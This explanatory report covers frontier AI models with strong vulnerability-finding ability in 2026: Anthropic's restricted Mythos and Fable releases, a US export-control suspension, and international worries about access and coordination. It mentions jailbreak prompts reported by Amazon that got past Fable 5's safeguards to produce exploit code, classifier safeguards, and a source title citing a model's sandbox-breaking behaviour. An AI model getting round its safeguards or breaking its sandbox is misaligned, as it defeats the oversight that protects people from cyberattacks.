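# Government Concern over AI Built in One Country, and International Coordination on AI Security

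## What happened in 2026 to make one country's AI a concern abroad?

In 2026 a few companies in the United States built artificial intelligence (AI) models that could find security flaws in software, and write code to exploit them, at a level few human specialists reach. The companies chose which outsiders could use these models, though for part of June the US government made that choice for one company. The models were finding flaws in operating systems and browsers that banks, hospitals and ministries use all over the world, so other governments had a stake in these American decisions. Some began to ask for access, for warnings, or for models of their own. International coordination on AI security means the arrangements through which governments and companies might share this access and these warnings across borders. The main models in this account are Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, both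 built by Anthropic, a San Francisco company.

### From flaw to exploit to patch

All large programs contain mistakes, most of which do little damage. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something its owner did not intend. Security specialists call it a zero-day if the product's maker does not yet know about it. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability.

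Some vulnerabilities take more work to exploit than others. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the first Mythos model, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. On Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had to chain several vulnerabilities together before an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

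A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Somebody first has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the software's maker privately, and keep it secret until a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic said that it had reported the OpenBSD and Linux flaws to the people who maintain those systems, and that they had patched them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but the company can use it later to prove what it had found. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, so a hospital that puts off the update remains exposed.

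Finding software flaws used to require expertise that few people had, which is one reason some survived for decades. By early June 2026, the first organisations with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

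Attackers and defenders both start by reading code to look for a weak point. The defender then writes a patch and the attacker an exploit, but defenders sometimes build exploits too, to establish that a reported flaw is serious. They also carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test. A request to search a program for flaws can therefore look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. This is the main difficulty in designing safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or redirect dangerous requests. Safeguards need to hinder attackers without getting in the way of the people doing the repairs.

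### Who builds these models

Mythos is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Other developers could expect to reach similar hacking skill by improving their own models' coding and reasoning, and Anthropic predicted in June that many would do so within six to twelve months.

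Few companies are at or near the AI frontier, and most of them are in two countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. The field was narrower for advanced cyber capability in mid-2026. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) identified two companies, both American, that were vetting organisations and deciding which of them got the less restricted models. This count is a crude measure of concentration because it leaves out any developer that kept a comparable model to itself. Still, a foreign bank or ministry that wanted such a model in June 2026 could apply only to these two American companies.

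Anthropic's customers send their requests to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, so Anthropic can cut off any customer, in any country, within hours. Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, have instead released open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters and run such a model, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

### April to early June: a company restricts its own model

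When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. No law or order required the company to withhold it, but Anthropic had judged general release too risky after using the model to find what it described as thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also expected similar capabilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

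Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme, meaning that only users chosen by the developer or a government can use the model. The aim was to give Mythos first to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic named twelve launch members, all headquartered in the United States: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

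Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials, and it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

Accounts of the next step differ in their dates and counts. According to Anthropic's own page, the programme added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its roughly 50 initial partners on 2 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) also gives a total of about 200 organisations, but puts the number of countries at 15.

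The new members came from sectors such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

Anthropic declined to name the new members, so the public knows about them from the press. The Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, listed 14 of the countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list from TechCrunch. Eight are in Europe: France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. The others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. TechCrunch described them all as friendly to the United States. The Financial Times also reported that NATO and ENISA, the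 European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a version of the model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic described the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards.

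Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin for error. It still warned at launch that nobody could make such a system stop every jailbreak. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and they can be narrow, unlocking one particular behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of behaviours.

### June: a government's order

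On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. An export control is a legal limit on giving goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the rule depended on nationality rather than location, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would lose access, while an American customer in Toronto would not.

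The government's order barred foreigners from using the two models and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so to comply it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases.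 It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the US use of export controls on frontier models. The firm told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to establish their users' nationality.

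Access came back in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a copy of the letter reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The partners were a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick did not mention any change for Fable 5, which remained unavailable.

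On the same day, OpenAI said it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners the US government had approved. The administration had asked it to do so. This case lies between the other two because OpenAI had not received an export control order like Anthropic's, but Wingrove and Metz describe it as acting under pressure from the administration.

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick confirmed the change, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised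 designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the partners could test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On 30 June, only some US organisations had regained it, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over the remaining domestic and international Glasswing partners. A partner abroad could therefore still be waiting after the legal bar had ended.

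### Who has access now

From July the restrictions on Mythos were again Anthropic's own policy, though the company continued to work with the US government to widen direct access. On 21 August it added indirect access through a tool called Claude Security. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but could not ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when a user can prompt the model freely, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a suggested patch. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

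Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. Fable was on general release, while Mythos remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the invitation-only arrangement with an application process for organisations. It extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos, having previously covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, and divided the program into three levels of access. Glasswing's existing members were to move to a level called Specialized Access.

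The current versions date from 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| User | What the user gets | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Fable 5.2, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology | General release |
| Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.2 scans of their code, with findings to act on | Claude Security, with no separate vetting |
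| Security organisations | Mythos 5.2 itself | Application to the Cyber Verification Program |
| Biomedical research organisations | Mythos 5.2 itself | Application to the Life Sciences Verification Program |

Fable's safeguards have also become less intrusive. Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards protect as well as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable still refuses to do penetration testing or write exploits, and passes those requests to Opus 4.8.

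Users without verification can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code for security, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own programs. Classifiers may interrupt them if they try to analyse malware or check that an exploit works. For that work they need the verification programme, which is open to customers on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic reviews the applications itself.

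## What do governments fear when the leading AI is built in one country?

A foreign ministry that wants Mythos has to persuade Anthropic to supply it, and in June 2026 even Anthropic's agreement was not enough. Officials abroad disliked this dependence for several reasons, often given together. Some expected attacks from whoever first obtained a similar model. Others worried about losing a tool they relied on, what the US government might do with it, or learning too late what the newest version could do. These fears call for different remedies. For example, a ministry with a guaranteed subscription to Mythos would still know nothing about the next model until Anthropic chose to describe it.

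### Exposure without access

Banks and power companies in most countries run the same few operating systems and browsers. Attackers who obtain a model like Mythos can search that software for flaws, and a country whose defenders have no such model can't search it first. Attackers don't have to be Anthropic's customers to get one, because another developer might release a comparable model or someone might access Mythos without permission. Two weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorized access.

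Financial authorities were among the first to react. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report from April, the European Central Bank began quietly questioning banks about their defences, and Canada's finance minister compared the threat to a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The governor of the Bank of England warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". Britain was then the only country outside the United States with access to the model, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The British government learned from testing how dangerous the model was, but British banks still had to find and repair the flaws in their own systems.

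Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos and relied on a meeting with Anthropic staff in San Francisco for information about it. Afterwards, she spoke of "a paradigm change in the nature of cyber threats". Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see those findings. When they learned of the findings, euro-area finance ministers and several EU member states demanded access to Mythos, The Next Web reported.

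The best reply came from Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence in Canada, which was one of the countries without access. He met Anthropic in April and called its decision to work with defenders first "the responsible path", as Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026) reported. He said it gave the people protecting critical systems a head start. That head start also helps countries without access, because the early members of Project Glasswing make much of the software that everyone else runs. When Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, a bank in Frankfurt can install the same patch as a bank in New York. A general release in April would have given the model to the Frankfurt bank and its attackers on the same day.

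The reply does not cover software built for a single government, though. Glasswing's members have no particular reason to examine a tax system that one government commissioned for itself thirty years ago. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), estimates that old systems take weeks or months to patch, and predicts that models of this kind will favour attackers until defenders have built them into their own tools. Countries with access face that delay too, but they can start earlier on the software that nobody else will check.

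### Dependence

A customer whose work depends on Mythos or Fable can lose access overnight, as every customer did on 12 June when Anthropic complied with the US export control directive.

Two days later Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew a lesson from it while visiting Ireland before the G7 summit. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that governments would be wrong to accept the situation and fail to diversify. He linked this to trade. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and he wants to double exports to other countries within a decade.

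The European Union had reached a similar view before the order. Early in June it launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative to reduce its reliance on foreign technology, including American AI and cloud services, and planned to greatly expand data centres and semiconductor production. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of the initiative, on "avoiding risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers, one company or one third country". A customer can avoid depending on one company by signing with a competitor, but if the competitor is in the same country, the customer still depends on that country's government.

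The EU faced both kinds when it tried to get access to Mythos. By late April the Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on how to share the model. After another meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on security arrangements, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The US issued its order while they were negotiating.

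Some accounts, including The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), say the order cut off ENISA's access. That is hard to reconcile with the ENISA official's statement, and it seems more likely that the EU lost an offer of access than a service it was already using. Either way, the Commission now had to negotiate with the White House as well as with Anthropic. The British government asked Washington for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

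ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The export controls account for only 18 days of the delay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, complicated by the US restrictions, and says that access remained uncertain for foreign institutions even after Washington had eased those restrictions.

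Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that the interruption was short and the alternatives were poor. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, and Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, dismissed the controls as "teething problems". The White House told Axios that its policy balanced innovation against security concerns that its allies share. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, said that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

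This is a good argument for continuing to use American models, but a weaker one for relying on them without a backup, since the June order came with almost no warning. Gartner, a technology research firm, said it was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again.

### Strategic advantage

The country that hosts the developer can also use the model. An intelligence agency with a tool that finds zero-days could keep some secret and use them to break into foreign networks. The advantage is larger if the target has no comparable tool, because the flaws then stay unpatched longer. The Strategist's article asks why any state would give its rivals the means to patch all their bugs.

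In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said that the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview. The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and belongs to the Department of Defense, which had by then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to stop its contractors from using the company's products. Reuters wrote in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the claim.

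According to a later Financial Times report, summarized in TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then used it to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive operations. Anthropic had reportedly also placed a handful of engineers inside the agency to help it adapt the model. The newspaper's anonymous sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but they did not know whether the engineers were assisting any active operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims*. There is no public evidence of an attack.

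Officials in Beijing see Mythos as a potential offensive weapon, people familiar with their thinking told Bloomberg in August. They also question why Anthropic denies China access to the model for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run the software in which Mythos found flaws. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai linked the concern to a broader suspicion that American AI companies could pass customer data to the US government or military.

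In April, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff at a Carnegie Endowment conference in Singapore and urged the company to give China access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper's summary of New York Times reporting, describes the meeting as "track two" dialogue, in which people outside government sound out ideas before diplomats take them up. It is unclear whether the representative spoke for Beijing. The White House's National Security Council took the approach seriously, and some officials saw it as one of several ways for China to get the most advanced American AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington said publicly in April only that China was not familiar with the specifics of Mythos and supported a peaceful, secure and open cyberspace.

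The request shows why sharing an AI model does not easily resolve this fear. China could have used Mythos to repair its banks' software or to attack someone else's, and Anthropic had no way to provide the model for repairs and be sure it wouldn't be used for attacks.

A common reply is that China would have done the same. The Strategist's article says it is obvious that Beijing would not have released such a model before its Ministry of State Security had made full use of it, and notes that every developed country has offensive cyber capabilities. That may be true, but it does not reassure a potential target. Project Glasswing is more reassuring. Whenever a partner finds a flaw and the software's maker patches it, the NSA loses a possible way in, along with everyone else. A government interested only in offence would have had little reason to let outside organisations look for flaws to repair.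 Still, the NSA can search for flaws on its own and need not report what it finds to Anthropic's partners.

### Late knowledge

A developer knows what its new model can do before anyone else, and governments in other countries can prepare only for the capabilities they have heard about. Britain learned quickly in April, when AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its own evaluation within about a week of the announcement. The evaluation confirmed that the model could carry out complex attacks that no earlier model had completed.

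In September AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials were anxious about this and feared it was a sign of what was to come, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). The article also describes a wider worry in London that American companies are becoming more restrictive towards foreign institutions, in line with President Trump's views. Britain had been better informed than any other foreign government, so its exclusion was a bad sign for the others.

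This fear is arguably premature. Anthropic announced Mythos two months before it put any version on general sale, and anyone could read AISI's evaluation, including governments that had never used the model. Version 5.1 may also have changed too little to need a new evaluation abroad. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left AISI out.

But all of that openness was voluntary. The Miami Herald reported that the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, who advises the Inter-American Development Bank, objected that a company could restrict access using criteria that are "opaque and unappealable". A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own or its government's use would also not have to tell foreign governments, and no treaty gives them a right to inspect.

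### The host country's case

American officials and companies have their own reasons for keeping control, including the risk of misuse. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that even officials who disliked Anthropic thought its tools could help US national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. Governments and companies were also bombarding Anthropic with requests, and it told the New York Times that they varied in their ability to evaluate a model like Mythos safely. Each new user also adds passwords that could be stolen and an institution whose staff the company has to trust.

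The same concern was behind the June order, but the evidence for it was thinner. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, besides receiving Amazon's warning about Fable's safeguards, the administration feared that people in China had gained unauthorised access. The basis for that suspicion is unclear. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations, and a source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Allies who doubted the June decision had some grounds to, because a sound reason for controlling a model does not justify every use of that control.

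Washington also expects its lead to be short. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that China was about six months behind at the frontier. By May some American officials and people in the industry put the gap at nine months to a year, while others warned against underestimating how fast China had caught up before. If the lead lasts only months, the United States has limited time to repair its own systems, and giving the model away would shorten that time.

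Competition with China is also a reason to share American models with other countries. In a paper published in May, Anthropic warned that China could gain advantages over democracies without having the best models, by putting nearly as good ones to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*. Countries that can't rely on American models are likely to buy the Chinese ones. Trump said in July that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that the United States would "come in second to China". Strict control therefore makes more sense for China than for a country like Canada.

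### What can a country without a frontier developer do?

Such a country could try to build its own model, buy from several suppliers, bargain for access, or work with other countries in the same position. Most of the detailed advice comes from think tanks in Australia, Britain and the United States, and few recommend only one of these options.

A country that built its own frontier model would no longer depend on foreign AI, and its defenders would have a tool of their own. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, advises Australia against trying. It cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each spent billions on domestic AI, and none has produced a model that performs as well as the leading American or Chinese ones. The Lowy Institute,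 also in Sydney, thinks countries should build sovereign AI where they can, but calls it unrealistic to compete with the superpowers in every area.

Having the best model matters more in cybersecurity than in many other uses of AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued in February that countries like the UK and Canada should concentrate on using AI in factories, hospitals and shipping, where a model close to the best is good enough. A hospital loses little by scheduling its operating theatres with last year's model. But the advice doesn't suit cybersecurity, because a defender using last year's model may miss flaws that an attacker can find with this year's. The United States Studies Centre makes the same point about finding malware.

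The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes full technological sovereignty as unachievable for Europe. It expects European systems to handle more national security data while businesses continue to use American technology. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. The switch would ease the fear of foreign spying by keeping sensitive data out of American hands, but it would not give Europe a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

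Diversifying suppliers is cheaper, and Carney advised it. The EU has already done so to some extent. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding access, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier*. ENISA also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it had Mythos 5, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos, le modèle d'IA le plus puissant*. A second American supplier protects Europe against a dispute with Anthropic, but much less against the US government, which in June also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

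The obvious suppliers outside American control are Chinese. Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, argues that Chinese developers, already cheaper, can now claim to be more reliable too. Leicht thinks their open-weight models will be an attractive backup for some applications, since a customer can run a downloaded copy at relatively little risk. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best of them can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does. China could restrict this supply as well. In July a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which often signals official thinking, proposed that China release future models in tiers according to their power and risk. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind newer models each year.

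Governments can bargain for access to the best models. ASPI compares frontier AI to advanced weapons: the United States sells Australia the F-35 fighter but has never sold it the F-22. It argues that Australia should therefore use the alliance to secure privileged access, and invest in critical minerals and computing infrastructure so that other countries also need Australia. The United States Studies Centre wants the Australian government to push for priority access for allies or, failing that, a tiered system in which national security agencies and vetted defenders could use the most powerful models. It also proposes that independent experts examine suspected jailbreaks so that a government blocks a model only on verifiable evidence, a rule that would have required a published reason for the June order.

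Allies' attempts to bargain have had discouraging results so far. Britain, one of the United States' closest allies, gained nothing in June. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview. Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, thinks an American licensing regime for AI models is inevitable, but expects it to be informal and without consistent rules. Under such a system, an ally could negotiate good terms and then lose them when officials in Washington changed their minds.

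Allies would have more to bargain with if they acted together. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are all crucial to the semiconductor supply chain, and that no American export control regime for frontier AI could work without such partners. The Lowy Institute bases its whole recommendation on this idea, which it calls "power dilution". It argues that the more countries hold a stake in AI, through minerals, energy, chips or data centres, the harder it is for any one of them to dominate. It would even support a global treaty to share the gains from AI. ASPI makes a narrower proposal, that Australia invest in partnerships with Japan, South Korea, France, Britain and Canada.

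Chatham House, a London think tank, has argued for cooperation since the spring. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to conclude that middle powers, countries with some international influence but without a superpower's resources, are stronger together. By October, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, had jointly called for measures to control frontier models, and Solomon had come to London to urge coalitions of like-minded countries. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), also from Chatham House, notes that Britain did not sign the joint statement and that it was so far only a call to action.

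None of the signatories has yet threatened to withhold minerals or chip-making equipment over access to AI. Doing so would risk a trade dispute with the country that supplies the models they want, and each signatory would be tempted to settle for a private deal. A coalition also couldn't settle everything by itself. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, but thinks it can do so only if the United States and China take part.

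## In what sense is the threat global?

Governments that want to form a coalition on AI security have to explain what problem they share. They usually say the threat is global, which can mean several things. It is fairly easy to show that one software flaw can expose many countries, and that damage in one country can spread to others. It is harder to show that all countries are in similar danger, or that none can protect itself without foreign help.

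### Who makes the claim

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries signed a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

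The agencies asked company boards and executives to do five things: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with old, unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They conceded that these measures "are not new". They also recommended using AI for defence, while the US order was keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

The word "global" does not appear in the agencies' text. A single hospital could carry out everything on their list without speaking to anyone abroad, and the agencies mention international cooperation only at the end, where they describe how they share threat information among themselves. The broader claim came from a security vendor. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, quotes Graeme Stewart of Check Point, who called for a global coalition and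 said that tackling the threat "goes well beyond the means of a single country".

Some press coverage also made the forecast more precise than it was. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, but the agencies' text contains no such date. CyberScoop also notes that the agencies did not specifically cite any secret sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether they knew more than the developers had already published.

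The second appeal explicitly used the word "global". On 27 August more than 100 organisations signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. According to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), they included Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard. The signatories wrote that cyber capabilities were advancing worldwide and this "means a global response is necessary".

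The signatories asked every organisation to treat its defences as an emergency second only to critical business operations. They wanted security companies to make AI tools usable for the people who run power and water systems, and to share threat intelligence (information on who is attacking, how, and what traces they leave). They asked governments to fund defence, coordinate the response to incidents around the world, widen access to restricted models and "impose costs on attackers". They asked AI companies to provide access, money, training and hands-on help. The signatories set no deadlines and pledged no specific sums for any of this, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted.

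The letter's argument also has a gap, because a problem can occur worldwide without needing a worldwide response. Burglary happens in every country, and each country deals with it mostly through its own police and locks. To justify a global response, the signatories would have to show that one country's security depends on what happens in another.

### How harm crosses borders

The threat is global most directly because countries use the same software. A hospital in Chile and a ministry in Poland may run the same version of Windows, so a flaw in that version affects both. An attacker who writes an exploit for the flaw can try it on both, and both can install the same patch.

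Attackers don't need to be in the same country as their victims. They can work from a country whose police will not arrest them, and they can route their traffic through computers in several others. Investigators then need help from governments that may not want to give it. A former intelligence official, writing in The Cipher Brief, expects AI to let non-experts coordinate intrusions that used to take a trained team, and lists mid-tier criminal groups among those who would benefit. If that is right, an attack using an American model, or a copy of a Chinese one, could begin almost anywhere.

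Finally, an organisation can suffer from an attack on somebody else. A bank may depend on a payments company abroad, a factory on a foreign supplier, and thousands of businesses on the same cloud provider. If an attack shuts one of these down, its customers may have to stop work even if their own computers have no flaws.

NotPetya, an outbreak of malicious software in June 2017, spread in all these ways. The attackers broke into the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. Customers received the malware in what looked like an ordinary update. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the victims' files.

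Once inside a company, NotPetya spread between computers automatically. It relied partly on a Windows exploit that, by most accounts, was developed by the NSA and later stolen. Microsoft had released a patch in March, three months before the outbreak, but many companies had not installed it. The malware also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter others on the same network, including some that had the patch.

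The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices there. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx each lost hundreds of millions. The White House assessed the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but the malware also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

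NotPetya shows that attackers can aim at one country and hit dozens, although it did not involve AI and so can't show how much more damage a model like Mythos would make possible. It also counts against the idea that a state gains safety by keeping software flaws secret, since American companies were among the victims of an exploit that an American agency had apparently built. Still, Ukraine had by far the most infections, and a company with no connection to Ukraine, directly or through a partner's network, was in much less danger than the word "global" suggests.

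### One finder, many patchers

Defence against such an outbreak requires someone to find the flaw and a great many people to install the patch. The difference can be described in terms of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists traditionally assumed that the size of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also described best-shot goods, where the largest single contribution decides how much everyone gets, and weakest-link goods, where the smallest does.

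A sea wall around a low island is a weakest-link good if each family builds the stretch in front of its own land, because the water comes in at the lowest point. A cure for a disease is closer to a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to find it.

If three countries contribute 9, 6 and 2 units of effort, everyone receives the sum of the contributions (17), the largest (9) or the smallest (2), depending on the rule.

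| Rule | What everyone receives | If the strongest country adds 1 | If the weakest country adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Best-shot (maximum) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Weakest-link (minimum) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

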